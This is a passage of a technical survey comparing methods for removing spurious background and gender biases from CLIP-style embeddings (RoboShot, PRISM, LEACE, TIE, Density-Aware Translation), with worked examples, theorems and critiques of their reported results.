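| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 (84.4) | – | 68.8 (84.5) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 (87.6) | 71.1 (87.0) | 76.1 (86.2) |

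(For the missing entry, Chuang and colleagues print the same figures as for ResNet-50 on CelebA, which is probably a copying error.)

Calibration improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by 3 to 34 points, with little or no loss in average accuracy. The pairs have to name the class. When Chuang and colleagues left the class names out, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 dropped from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. In CLIP's text embeddings, the change from a land background to a water background evidently depends on which type of bird is named.

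The method requires no images or labels, but someone has to know the bias and write the prompts.

### RoboShot: asking a language model for the directions

Adila and colleagues designed RoboShot so that nobody has to name the bias. It uses a language model's answers in seven steps:

1. Ask for misleading differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, the answer might be "water background" and "land background".
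2. Ask for true differences. The answer might be "long beak" and "short beak".
3. Turn each pair of phrases into a direction by embedding both with the text encoder, subtracting one from the other and scaling the result to length one.
4. Replace each of the two sets of directions with an orthogonal basis, so that overlapping answers do not count twice.
5. Remove the misleading directions from the image embedding, one after another, and rescale the embedding after each.
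6. Amplify the helpful directions. For each one, $u$, replace $x$ with $x+\frac{\langle x,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}u$, which doubles the component along $u$.
7. Compare the result with the class embeddings as usual.

Step 4 matters when there are many classes. On PACS, which has seven classes in four visual styles, omitting this step cut the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 83.9% to 11.8%, because step 6 then amplified similar directions repeatedly.

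Adila and colleagues finish the example of the landbird over water with an imperfect direction, 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Its inner product with the image is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and its inner product with itself is 0.82. Step 5 therefore subtracts 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.805 times the direction:

- water: 0.7 − 0.805 × 0.9 = −0.0244
- landbird: 0.3 − 0.805 × 0.1 = 0.2195

The waterbird score is now −0.1415 and the landbird score is 0.1415, so the prediction is correct. Amplifying the helpful direction, 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird, changes the embedding to −0.0006 water + 0.4337 landbird and raises the landbird score to 0.26.

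The direction does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is $a$ water + $(1-a)$ landbird. Removing it corrects the prediction only if $a$ is above 0.7, the share of water in the image. At exactly 0.7, the direction coincides with the image embedding, so the projection deletes everything. At 0.6, the projection removes so much of the bird that the classifier predicts "waterbird" again.

Removal also hurts the classification of ordinary pictures, where the background helps. For a waterbird over water, removing 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird reduces the waterbird score from 0.46 to 0.24. In real embeddings, Adila and colleagues likewise found that removal moved images with a misleading background towards the correct class and those with a matching background away from it. Average accuracy falls when the second effect is larger.

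### The two theorems and their assumptions

Adila and colleagues also analyse when the correction should work. They treat every embedding as a weighted sum of $k$ orthogonal concepts, some spurious, some helpful and the rest neutral. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight of concept $i$ in the image before the correction and $A_i$ its weight afterwards. The direction intended for concept $t$ has a fixed weight $\gamma_t$ on that concept. Its weights on the other concepts are random and independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

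Their first theorem limits how much of a spurious concept $s$ remains on average:

$$\big|\mathbb E A_s\big|\;\le\;|\alpha_s|\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k-1}{\gamma_s^2}+\sum_{t\neq s}\frac{1}{\gamma_t^2}\Big),$$

where the sum covers all the other directions, both spurious and helpful. Less noise in the directions means that less of the concept is left. Their second theorem says that a helpful concept $r$ grows, provided that every spurious weight $\alpha_s$ is zero or negative:

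$$\mathbb E A_r\;\ge\;\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}\Big)\alpha_r .$$

Without noise, the spurious weight becomes zero and the helpful weight doubles.

With noise, the first bound weakens quickly as the number of concepts grows. For 101 concepts, $\gamma_s=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the first term in the bracket is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any reduction. A tighter version in the appendix lowers this term to 0.5, which still leaves about half of the concept.

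The sign condition in the second theorem is strange because water has a weight of +0.7 in the paper's own example. The condition appears to come from an error in the proof, where one term contains the spurious weights instead of the helpful weight. Correcting the term makes the condition unnecessary but slightly weakens the bound. Removing each spurious direction can reduce the helpful weight by up to a fraction $\sigma^2/\gamma_s^2$ of its value.

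The assumption of independent noise matters more. If a text encoder was trained on data where waterbirds appear mostly on water, its embedding of the phrase "water background" will probably include some waterbird features. This error points the same way every time, so averaging does not cancel it. The theorems also concern average weights, which do not determine accuracy.

### Results on nine datasets

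RoboShot's image tests covered Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS, VLCS (photographs from four sources) and CXR14 (chest X-rays). The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the correction on the two bias benchmarks.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 54.4 | 80.7 → 83.0 | 72.7 → 80.5 | 80.1 → 84.8 |
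| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 88.7 → 79.9 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 80.6 → 85.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 → 41.0 | 72.0 → 50.9 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 81.8 → 86.3 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 → 54.8 | 90.1 → 78.5 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 82.3 → 86.0 |

Across the five image datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 17 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were ALIGN on Waterbirds, ALIGN on PACS, and AltCLIP on CelebA. On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.6%.

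Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 9 points for ViT-L/14, 12 for AltCLIP and 21 for ALIGN, so the abstract's description of the loss in overall accuracy as trivial is not true of this dataset. ALIGN ended up close to random guessing. Adila and colleagues attribute this to ALIGN's text embeddings, in which the misleading and helpful directions are hard to tell apart, so removing one damages the other. Amplifying the helpful directions without removing the misleading ones raised ALIGN's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4%.

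For the CLIP models, removal usually accounted for most of the gain on Waterbirds. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 50.4% with removal alone and 30.2% with amplification alone. Better directions also helped. In a separate test, removing only the difference between "land" and "water" gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, hardly above the uncorrected 29.6%. Adila and colleagues then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged their embeddings to cancel out anything specific to individual phrases. Worst-group accuracy rose to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

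The other four datasets consist of text. Adila and colleagues classified them with embeddings from BERT and OpenAI's Ada, using only the removal step. Worst-group accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and embedding model, but the gain depended on where the directions came from. On CivilComments and HateXplain, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, the directions came from existing annotations of the social groups each text mentions, and worst-group accuracy rose by 2 to 14 points. On product reviews and texts about men or women, the directions came from a language model, and it rose by at most 1.2 points. These results are weak evidence that the fully automatic method works on text. ChatGPT, when asked for the answer directly, also did much better than RoboShot on the last two tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 73.5% and 86.6%, compared with 63.8% and 60.1% for RoboShot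 on Ada embeddings. It did worse than RoboShot on the toxicity tasks.

Adila and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy. The plain average over the 25 combinations in their main tables is 6.4 points, so they must have averaged some other way to get the larger figure.

They also report that RoboShot beats the uncorrected model when a weaker language model supplies the answers, but their figures for CLIP ViT-B/32 do not fully support this. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

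| Source of the directions | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA | 36.5 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 18.2 |

With the three weaker models, the corrected result was below the uncorrected one in five of twelve cases and equal to it in one. These language models are all old, and a user in late 2026 would have no reason to choose one. But the figures show that a bad list of differences can make the classifier worse.

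### Learning the projection

Adila and colleagues also offer a variant for users with some images, which they call label-free adaptation. It learns a matrix $\Pi$ by gradient descent on unlabelled images. The loss is the average inner product of $\Pi x$ with the misleading directions minus its average inner product with the helpful ones:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\langle\Pi x,v^j\rangle-\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\langle\Pi x,u^k\rangle .$$

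Training starts from the matrix that best reproduces RoboShot's corrections. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the variant raised worst-group accuracy from 80.5% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 25.0% to 36.5% on VLCS. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 55.2%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

The name is a little misleading, because the method uses labelled validation images to choose the best version of $\Pi$. A set of 100 worked nearly as well as the full validation set. The loss also has no minimum and keeps falling as $\langle\Pi x,v\rangle$ becomes more negative, so long training would push every image towards land instead of making the background irrelevant. Very small learning rates and selection by validation accuracy presumably prevent this. A user without labelled images could not tell when to stop training.

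Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, a paper presented at the ICCV conference, learn the matrix from text alone. A language model receives the class names, lists attributes that might be spuriously linked to them, and writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute. Let $t_{a,y}$ be the embedding of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$. Leaving out the averaging, the loss is

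$$\sum_{a\neq a'}\big(1-\langle Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a',y}\rangle\big)+\sum_{y\neq y'}\max\big(0,\;\langle Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a,y'}\rangle-m\big).$$

The first sum brings together descriptions of the same class in different settings, such as a waterbird on a lake and one in a forest. The second separates descriptions of different classes in the same setting until their similarity is below a margin $m$, for which 0.6 worked best. The user then multiplies the image and prompt embeddings by $P$. CLIP itself does not change, but PRISM still requires training because $P$ is learned by gradient descent. Molahasani and colleagues also describe a training-free version, PRISM-mini, which projects out the embeddings of the listed attributes with the formula that Chuang and colleagues use.

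The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent as reported by Molahasani and colleagues, with the average in brackets.

| Method | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.4 (89.3) | 72.8 (87.6) | 38.3 (92.8) | 75.8 (82.4) |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5 (92.6) | 82.6 (84.4) | 62.0 (91.7) | 70.3 (79.2) |
| PRISM | 84.2 (93.6) | 84.0 (86.9) | 70.2 (91.9) | 83.3 (89.0) |

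On ViT-L/14, PRISM comes close to the methods in the second section that train on labelled images. On ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is lower than the 74.0% achieved by the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues, but PRISM's average accuracy is 13 points higher.

Learning from text can only help with images if CLIP makes similar mistakes on both. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by classifying the scene descriptions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for the descriptions and 38.3% for the images, but the worst groups differed. The group with 33.1% accuracy on descriptions had 87.6% on images. Text can therefore be used to detect a bias, but not to identify exactly which images it affects.

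PRISM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the language model that writes the descriptions. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, GPT-4o's descriptions gave the 84.0% in the table, the smaller GPT-4o mini's gave 81.6%, and those of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave 77.9%. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave 68.3% and a Llama model gave 58.9%, both below the uncorrected classifier's 72.8%. General ability does not fully explain the order, since o1 did worse than GPT-4o mini. Accuracy also varied with the margin and the number of descriptions, and Molahasani and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for Waterbirds as for CelebA. A user with a new task and no labelled images would have to guess these settings.

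### Removing only part of the attribute

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, try to limit how much useful information projection removes. They object that earlier methods remove the embeddings of whole prompts, so that projecting out "a photo of a male doctor" deletes some of the information about doctors along with the information about gender. This objection applies less to the prompts that Chuang and colleagues used for Waterbirds, which name a background but no bird.

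Their method removes only the differences between groups. A language model inserts each group into the user's prompt, giving "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and rewords each version several times. The average over the rewordings, scaled to length one, represents the group. The differences between these averages span the attribute directions. The method then splits an embedding $e$ of length one into a part $e_\parallel$ along those directions and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to them, and combines the two again in new proportions:

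$$u=\alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\lVert e_\parallel\rVert$ returns the original embedding, and $\alpha=0$ is full projection. Lian and colleagues measure the remaining bias by $\alpha$ and the loss of meaning by $1-\langle u,e\rangle$. Any value between the two extremes trades one against the other. Their formula for $\alpha$ picks the point where both are the same fraction of their largest possible values:

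$$\alpha^*=\frac{E-\lVert e_\perp\rVert\sqrt{E^2-\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2}}{E^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2},\qquad E=\lVert e_\parallel\rVert+\frac{1-\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}.$$

For example, if $\lVert e_\parallel\rVert=0.6$ and $\lVert e_\perp\rVert=0.8$, then $\alpha^*\approx0.24$. The attribute shrinks to 40% of its original size, and the loss of meaning is 0.08, which is 40% of the 0.2 loss from full projection.

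Partially removing a bias direction works better when applied to both the image and text encoders than to only one. The attribute's contribution to the similarity between an image and a prompt is the product of its components in the two embeddings. If each component shrinks to 40% of its original size, the contribution shrinks to about 16%. Full projection reduces the contribution to zero even when applied to only one encoder.

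Lian and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and a text changes by at most $\sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}$, where $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are the losses of meaning in the two embeddings. This is the "utility guarantee" of the title. In the example, where each embedding has a loss of 0.08, the bound is 0.8. CLIP similarities between images and matching words are often only about 0.24, so a change far smaller than 0.8 could reverse a prediction. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings, not accuracy on a task.

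Their results with CLIP ViT-L/14 are more encouraging for accuracy than for bias. For hair colour in CelebA, with groups defined by gender and age, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 54.0 to 56.5, while every other method tested lowered it. For the hair colour with the widest accuracy gap between groups, the gap narrowed only from 45.0 to 40.1 points. RoboShot narrowed it to 40.0 but lowered the F1 score to 52.3. In a search over Flickr30K photographs, the measure of gender imbalance in the results fell from 20.3 to 11.8, and the share of searches that found the right photograph among the first five fell by only 0.6 points. The choice of language model hardly mattered, probably because rewording a prompt is much easier than guessing a bias. However, the user has to name the attribute. All of these tests also used images of people, so they do not show how the method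 would handle backgrounds.

### What linear removal leaves behind or destroys

All of these methods assume that a bias lies along one or a few directions. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this assumption on word embeddings. An earlier method had removed the "she"-to-"he" direction from the embeddings of all words that are not gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and grouped them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words after the removal, compared with 99.9% before. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the removal, compared with 98.3% before.

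Removing the gender direction left words with the same neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures the bias but does not capture all of it.

The objection is weaker for zero-shot classification, because leftover information does harm only if the class prompts contain it too. They could well contain some, since boats, reeds and beaches probably have their own directions that overlap with "waterbird". The objection applies fully when a new classifier is trained on the corrected embeddings, because the classifier can learn to use whatever information remains.

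Correcting a bias direction in embeddings can leave most of the bias in a model's output. Chuang and colleagues corrected the CLIP text embeddings that Stable Diffusion uses to generate images, fitting a calibration matrix on 80 professions and testing it on 20 others. For the unseen professions, the average distance between the embeddings of the male and female versions of a prompt fell by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16. The gender imbalance in the generated images fell by only 14%, from 0.412 to 0.354, on a scale where about 0.71 means everyone is of one gender.

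Removing a bias direction can also remove information the task needs. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied methods that find the direction by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the unwanted concept. They proved that the probe can also use task features, even when the concept's features alone are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features also separate the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, because using them widens the margin between the two classes.

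Removing a bias direction that partly overlaps with a feature the task needs can introduce a new bias. Suppose an embedding has one entry for profession and one for gender, and a fair classifier uses only the sign of the first. The probe for gender gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession have the embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −1). Projecting out the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.12, −0.84), so the classifier now assigns the two people different professions.

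Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested a common procedure that repeatedly trains a probe for a concept and projects out the probe's direction. They started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so a good method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated. Stopping early was not safe either. On a synthetic dataset, when accuracy first began to drop, which is the usual signal to stop, changing the concept in a sentence already shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

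This proof does not cover directions from prompts, because they do not come from a trained probe. Complete collapse is also unlikely with prompts, since they give only a few directions to remove. But a text encoder trained on correlated data can similarly produce a direction that mixes the bias with features the task needs. The losses in average accuracy on Waterbirds are consistent with this.

*LEACE* (2023) answers part of the first objection. It uses examples with labels for the concept $Z$, such as the background of each image, and changes the embeddings so that their covariance with $Z$ is zero. No linear classifier can then predict $Z$ with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the correction as

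$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the embeddings, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ the pseudoinverse of its square root. In words, LEACE whitens the embeddings, removes the one direction that is correlated with a two-valued concept, and undoes the whitening. Among all corrections of this linear kind that reach zero covariance, it changes the embeddings least. The labels are necessary only for fitting the correction, not for applying it to new images.

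*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a single steering direction by plain projection is a special case of LEACE if the embeddings have mean zero, equal variance in all directions and no correlations. Real embeddings rarely meet these conditions, and a direction taken from prompts may not match the actual difference between images on land and images on water. RoboShot and the other prompt-based methods therefore lack LEACE's guarantee. That guarantee covers only linear classifiers, whereas Gonen and Goldberg trained a non-linear one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still rank examples by the concept better than chance, even when the groups have equal means.

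LEACE still removes information about the class when the concept and the class are correlated. For example, an embedding might have two features, $B$ for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and $W$ for the background (1 for water, −1 for land). If they match in 95% of the images, their correlation is 0.9. Applying LEACE to $W$ sets the background feature to zero and changes the bird feature to $B-0.9W$, which is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a waterbird on land. The sign is still right, but when the bird and background match, as they do in most images, the bird feature is only 0.1 in magnitude, and a little noise could reverse the prediction.

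*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE as requiring zero covariance with the concept, and SPLINCE, a method from 2025, as also preserving the covariance with the task label. In the example, SPLINCE would have to multiply $B-0.9W$ by about 5.3 to restore that covariance. A waterbird on water would then have the value 0.53 instead of 0.1, which helps a classifier with fixed weights. But a waterbird on land would have the value 10, so the values for unusual pictures would still be nineteen times as large as those for ordinary ones.

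A better remedy in this example is to fit LEACE on images in which birds and backgrounds are uncorrelated, so that it removes $W$ and leaves $B$ untouched. This requires enough images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, with labels for both the bird and the background. Deep Feature Reweighting uses the same data to retrain the last layer.

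## Correcting predictions with statistics from sample images

Projection subtracts a different amount from each image, depending on how much of its embedding lies along the bias direction. The two methods below instead use a sample of images to decide how far to correct. TIE measures how strongly a background shows up on average, and Density-Aware Translation measures how typical a new image is of each group.

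### TIE: the same shift for every image on a background

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, describe TIE, which works in three steps for each value $a$ of the spurious feature:

1. Embed a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction $v_a$.
2. Take sample images with background $a$ and average the inner products of their embeddings $h$ with that direction: $\lambda_a=\mathbb E[h^\top v_a]$.
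3. Shift every image with that background by the same vector, then classify as usual:
$$h' = h-\lambda_a v_a .$$

In the first section's example, the landbird over water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. If pictures on water have an average water component of 0.6, the shift leaves 0.1 water + 0.3 landbird. The waterbird score falls from 0.10 to −0.14, and the prediction becomes correct.

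Because classification uses inner products, the shift changes the score of class $c$ by a fixed amount:

$$\langle h',t_c\rangle=\langle h,t_c\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,t_c\rangle .$$

With two classes, TIE therefore only moves the decision threshold, separately for water and land backgrounds. The shift doesn't change how CLIP ranks images on water by their similarity to a waterbird.

Lu and colleagues derive the shift from a model in which the bird and the background are separate features with Gaussian noise. The ideal $\lambda_a$ weights both classes equally, which would require class labels. They use the plain average instead, because a test on Waterbirds found no significant difference between the two kinds of bird on the same background. This result does not prove that the averages are equal, and in a skewed sample nearly all the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds.

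They also argue that projection, as in RoboShot, beats TIE only when the bias direction is almost perfect. Their formula for projection contains an error. With a perfect direction, projection leaves only the bird, so its accuracy can't depend on how the class prompts weight the bird against the background, but in the formula it does. The corrected formula is more favorable to projection. Suppose the prompts weight the two equally and the direction has one part water to 0.2 parts waterbird. Worst-group accuracy in their model is then 78% for projection and 73% for TIE. With 0.8 parts waterbird, it is 56% for projection and 74% for TIE. TIE tolerates a bad direction better, but this comparison assumes that TIE is given each image's true background.

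### Known and inferred backgrounds

In practice, the basic version of TIE also needs someone to label the background of every test image before it can classify the bird. TIE* removes this requirement by using CLIP to find the background prompt that best fits the image, then applying the shift for that background.

If CLIP gets the background wrong, the shift goes in the wrong direction. In the example, mistaking water for land would add 0.6 water instead of subtracting it, which would raise the waterbird score from 0.10 to 0.34. Lu and colleagues report that most of TIE*'s failures come from such mistakes.

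The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Lu and colleagues report. ISIC is a set of skin-lesion photographs in which colour patches appear beside benign lesions. For ISIC they used BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for biomedical images.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 42.2 |
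| RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 53.3 |
| TIE* | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 61.1 |
| TIE | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 65.9 |

Knowing the true backgrounds raises the score on Waterbirds by 10 to 19 points. TIE can only move thresholds, yet ViT-L/14 reaches 78.8% with it, so much of that model's bias must be a constant shift from the background that leaves the bird recognisable.

TIE* is less impressive. It did not help ResNet-50, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because the text direction for the background does not match the image direction. On ViT-L/14, averaging each class's prompts over both backgrounds gave 64.2%, with a higher average accuracy than TIE* and without any sample images. TIE* is also sensitive to the wording of the background prompts. With ViT-L/14, it scored 54.0% with the vague words "fluid" and "ground", and 65.3% with specific ones such as "lake" and "farmland".

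A user can get better background labels by training a small separate network to recognise backgrounds. With 1,000 labelled images for training, this worked nearly as well on ViT-B/32 as using the known backgrounds, but it again requires labelling and training.

On ISIC, both versions raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points and left average accuracy close to 70%. However, the dataset contains no malignant lesions with a colour patch, so it cannot measure the error a doctor would fear most, in which the model calls a cancer benign because of a patch.

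### Why cosine similarity misses the shape of a group

TIE treats all images on a background alike, whereas Density-Aware Translation uses each image's position among the others. This method is motivated by the shape of CLIP's embedding cloud. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied CLIP ViT-B/32's embeddings of a standard set of captioned photographs, before the embeddings were scaled to length one. Images and texts occupied two separate shells, neither centred on the origin. The shells were stretched and tilted ellipsoids because the embeddings varied much more in some directions than in others. Common concepts lay closer to the average embedding than rare ones.

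Cosine similarity doesn't account for this stretching. A prompt is a single direction, and all images at the same angle to it get the same score. But suppose a group's images spread widely around their average in one direction and narrowly in another. An image can then be ordinary for the group at some distance along the wide direction but unusual at the same distance along the narrow one.

In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues describe such a group with the Kent distribution, a stretched bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

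$$\log p(z)=\kappa\,\gamma_1^\top z+\beta\big[(\gamma_2^\top z)^2-(\gamma_3^\top z)^2\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the group's average direction, $\gamma_2$ the wide direction and $\gamma_3$ the narrow one. The number $\kappa$ sets how tightly the group clusters, and $\beta$ sets how stretched it is. A prompt that points exactly along $\gamma_1$ captures the first term and misses the second. In an invented example with $\beta=20$, two images have the same cosine similarity to this prompt, but one is displaced by 0.3 along the wide direction and the other by 0.3 along the narrow one. Their log-densities differ by 2 × 20 × 0.09 = 3.6, so the first is about 37 times as likely under the group's distribution.

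### Density-Aware Translation

The method, DAT for short, compares each new image with a small set of reference images:

1. For each group, such as waterbirds on land, choose the same number of reference images. The selection picks images whose average is close to the group's average.
2. For a new image $z$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each reference set and compute the sparsity
$$D(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)},$$
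where $o$ runs over those neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference image. A value near 1 means that the new image is about as close to the references as they are to each other. A higher value means that it lies in a sparser region.
3. Compute the similarity $s$ between the image and a prompt that names the group, and divide it by the sparsity raised to a power $\lambda$:
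$$\tilde s=\frac{s}{D(z)^{\lambda}} .$$
4. For each class, also average the corrected scores with the uncorrected score of the plain class prompt. Predict the class that has the highest score of either kind.

In an invented example with $\lambda=1$, an image of a landbird over water scores 0.27 for the wrong group, waterbirds on water, and 0.25 for its own group, landbirds on water. Its sparsity is 1.4 among the waterbirds on water and 1.0 among the landbirds on water. Dividing each score by the corresponding sparsity lowers the wrong group's score to 0.27/1.4 ≈ 0.193 and leaves the correct group's score at 0.25, so the corrected prediction is landbirds on water.

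Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 on Waterbirds, where the sparsity values differ very little. With that exponent, a sparsity of 1.01 for the wrong group would reverse the result in the example. The text prompts then matter much less than the reference images, and DAT behaves rather like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### What the Bayes-alignment theorem assumes

A Bayes classifier picks the group under which the image is most likely, after allowing for how common each group is. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that DAT approximates this rule when all groups are equally common. They assume that sparsity tracks density, up to a bounded error $\epsilon$:

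$$\log D(z)=-\alpha\log p(z)+\eta+\epsilon(z),\qquad |\epsilon(z)|\le c .$$

Substituting this into the logarithmic form of the corrected score gives the text similarity plus $\alpha\lambda\log p(z)$ plus a bounded remainder. DAT then agrees with the Bayes rule whenever the difference in log-density between two groups outweighs the differences in the other two terms.

The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which looks doubtful for this measure. $D$ compares the spacing around the new image with the spacing around its neighbours, so an image in the middle of a tight cluster and one in the middle of a loose cluster both have a sparsity near 1, although the densities there can differ enormously. The reference images are also not a random sample of the group, because the selection favours sets whose average is close to the group's own. And since the Bayes rule here uses density alone,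 the text similarity counts as a disturbance, and agreement with the rule is closest when the prompts contribute nothing. The theorem gives a reason to expect reference images to help, but it does not explain why a user should combine them with text.

### Results with and without background labels

DAT requires the class and the background of every reference image. A variant, DAT*, uses CLIP with prompts to infer the backgrounds, as TIE* does. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. COVID-19 is a set of chest X-rays with gender as the spurious feature, and FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 classes, grouped by world region.

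| Method | Labels required | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | COVID-19 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIE* | none | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 50.2 | 19.8 |
| DAT* | class of reference images | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 18.6 |
| TIE | spurious feature of test images | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 52.2 | 20.2 |
| DAT | class and spurious feature of reference images | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 |

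On Waterbirds, DAT beat TIE with all three models, and both versions of DAT beat RoboShot. (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 69.6% for RoboShot with ResNet-50, but the gap they list beside it is consistent only with the 26.6% in Lu and colleagues' table.) DAT also reached 73.4% with ALIGN, a model that projection had made worse.

The results on the other datasets are less clear. The COVID-19 scores for TIE, DAT and DAT* equal 12/23, 15/23 and 21/29, so the worst groups probably have fewer than 30 images, and DAT's lead over TIE amounts to three X-rays. On FMoW, DAT* was slightly worse than TIE*, perhaps because CLIP cannot easily identify the continent in a satellite image. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, DAT and DAT* both scored 78.5%, slightly below the 78.9% without correction and below TIE's 82.6%.

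Part of the gain on Waterbirds can be achieved without labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also centred the image and text embeddings on the origin by subtracting the average of each set. With ViT-L/14, this alone raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 53.7%, and to 66.5% with prompts that name the background. That last figure is higher than TIE*'s, so a user with many unlabelled images might try centring first.

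### Is this still zero-shot use?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that using reference images still counts as out-of-the-box use, because the images never update the model's weights and the model did not see them in training. They add that rival methods also use data, since TIE's public code computes its shift from the benchmark's training images. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, also object that both TIE and TIE* depend on additional data for this step.

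A method can learn a task from labelled examples without updating any weights, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. DAT takes its reference images from the training set, or the validation set for CelebA, and sorts them by class. DAT* infers only the background, so someone still has to identify which reference images show waterbirds. Adding a third class would mean collecting labelled pictures of it on every background, whereas zero-shot classification would require one more prompt.

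DAT is better described as "few-shot without training". It keeps some of the advantages of out-of-the-box use, since the model stays unchanged and the user needs only its embeddings. TIE* comes much closer to zero-shot use because its sample images need no labels of any kind, though it still needs a batch of images and a description of the bias.

Whether DAT is called zero-shot affects which comparisons are fair. On Waterbirds, it uses 56 labelled images from each group, and Deep Feature Reweighting can retrain a last layer on the same data. The methods in the second section that train on labelled images are therefore fair comparisons for DAT, and several of them scored between 84% and 91% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare DAT only with methods they class as zero-shot. They also show that DAT does not need perfect labels, since worst-group accuracy hardly changed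 when they assigned 15% of the reference images to wrong groups.

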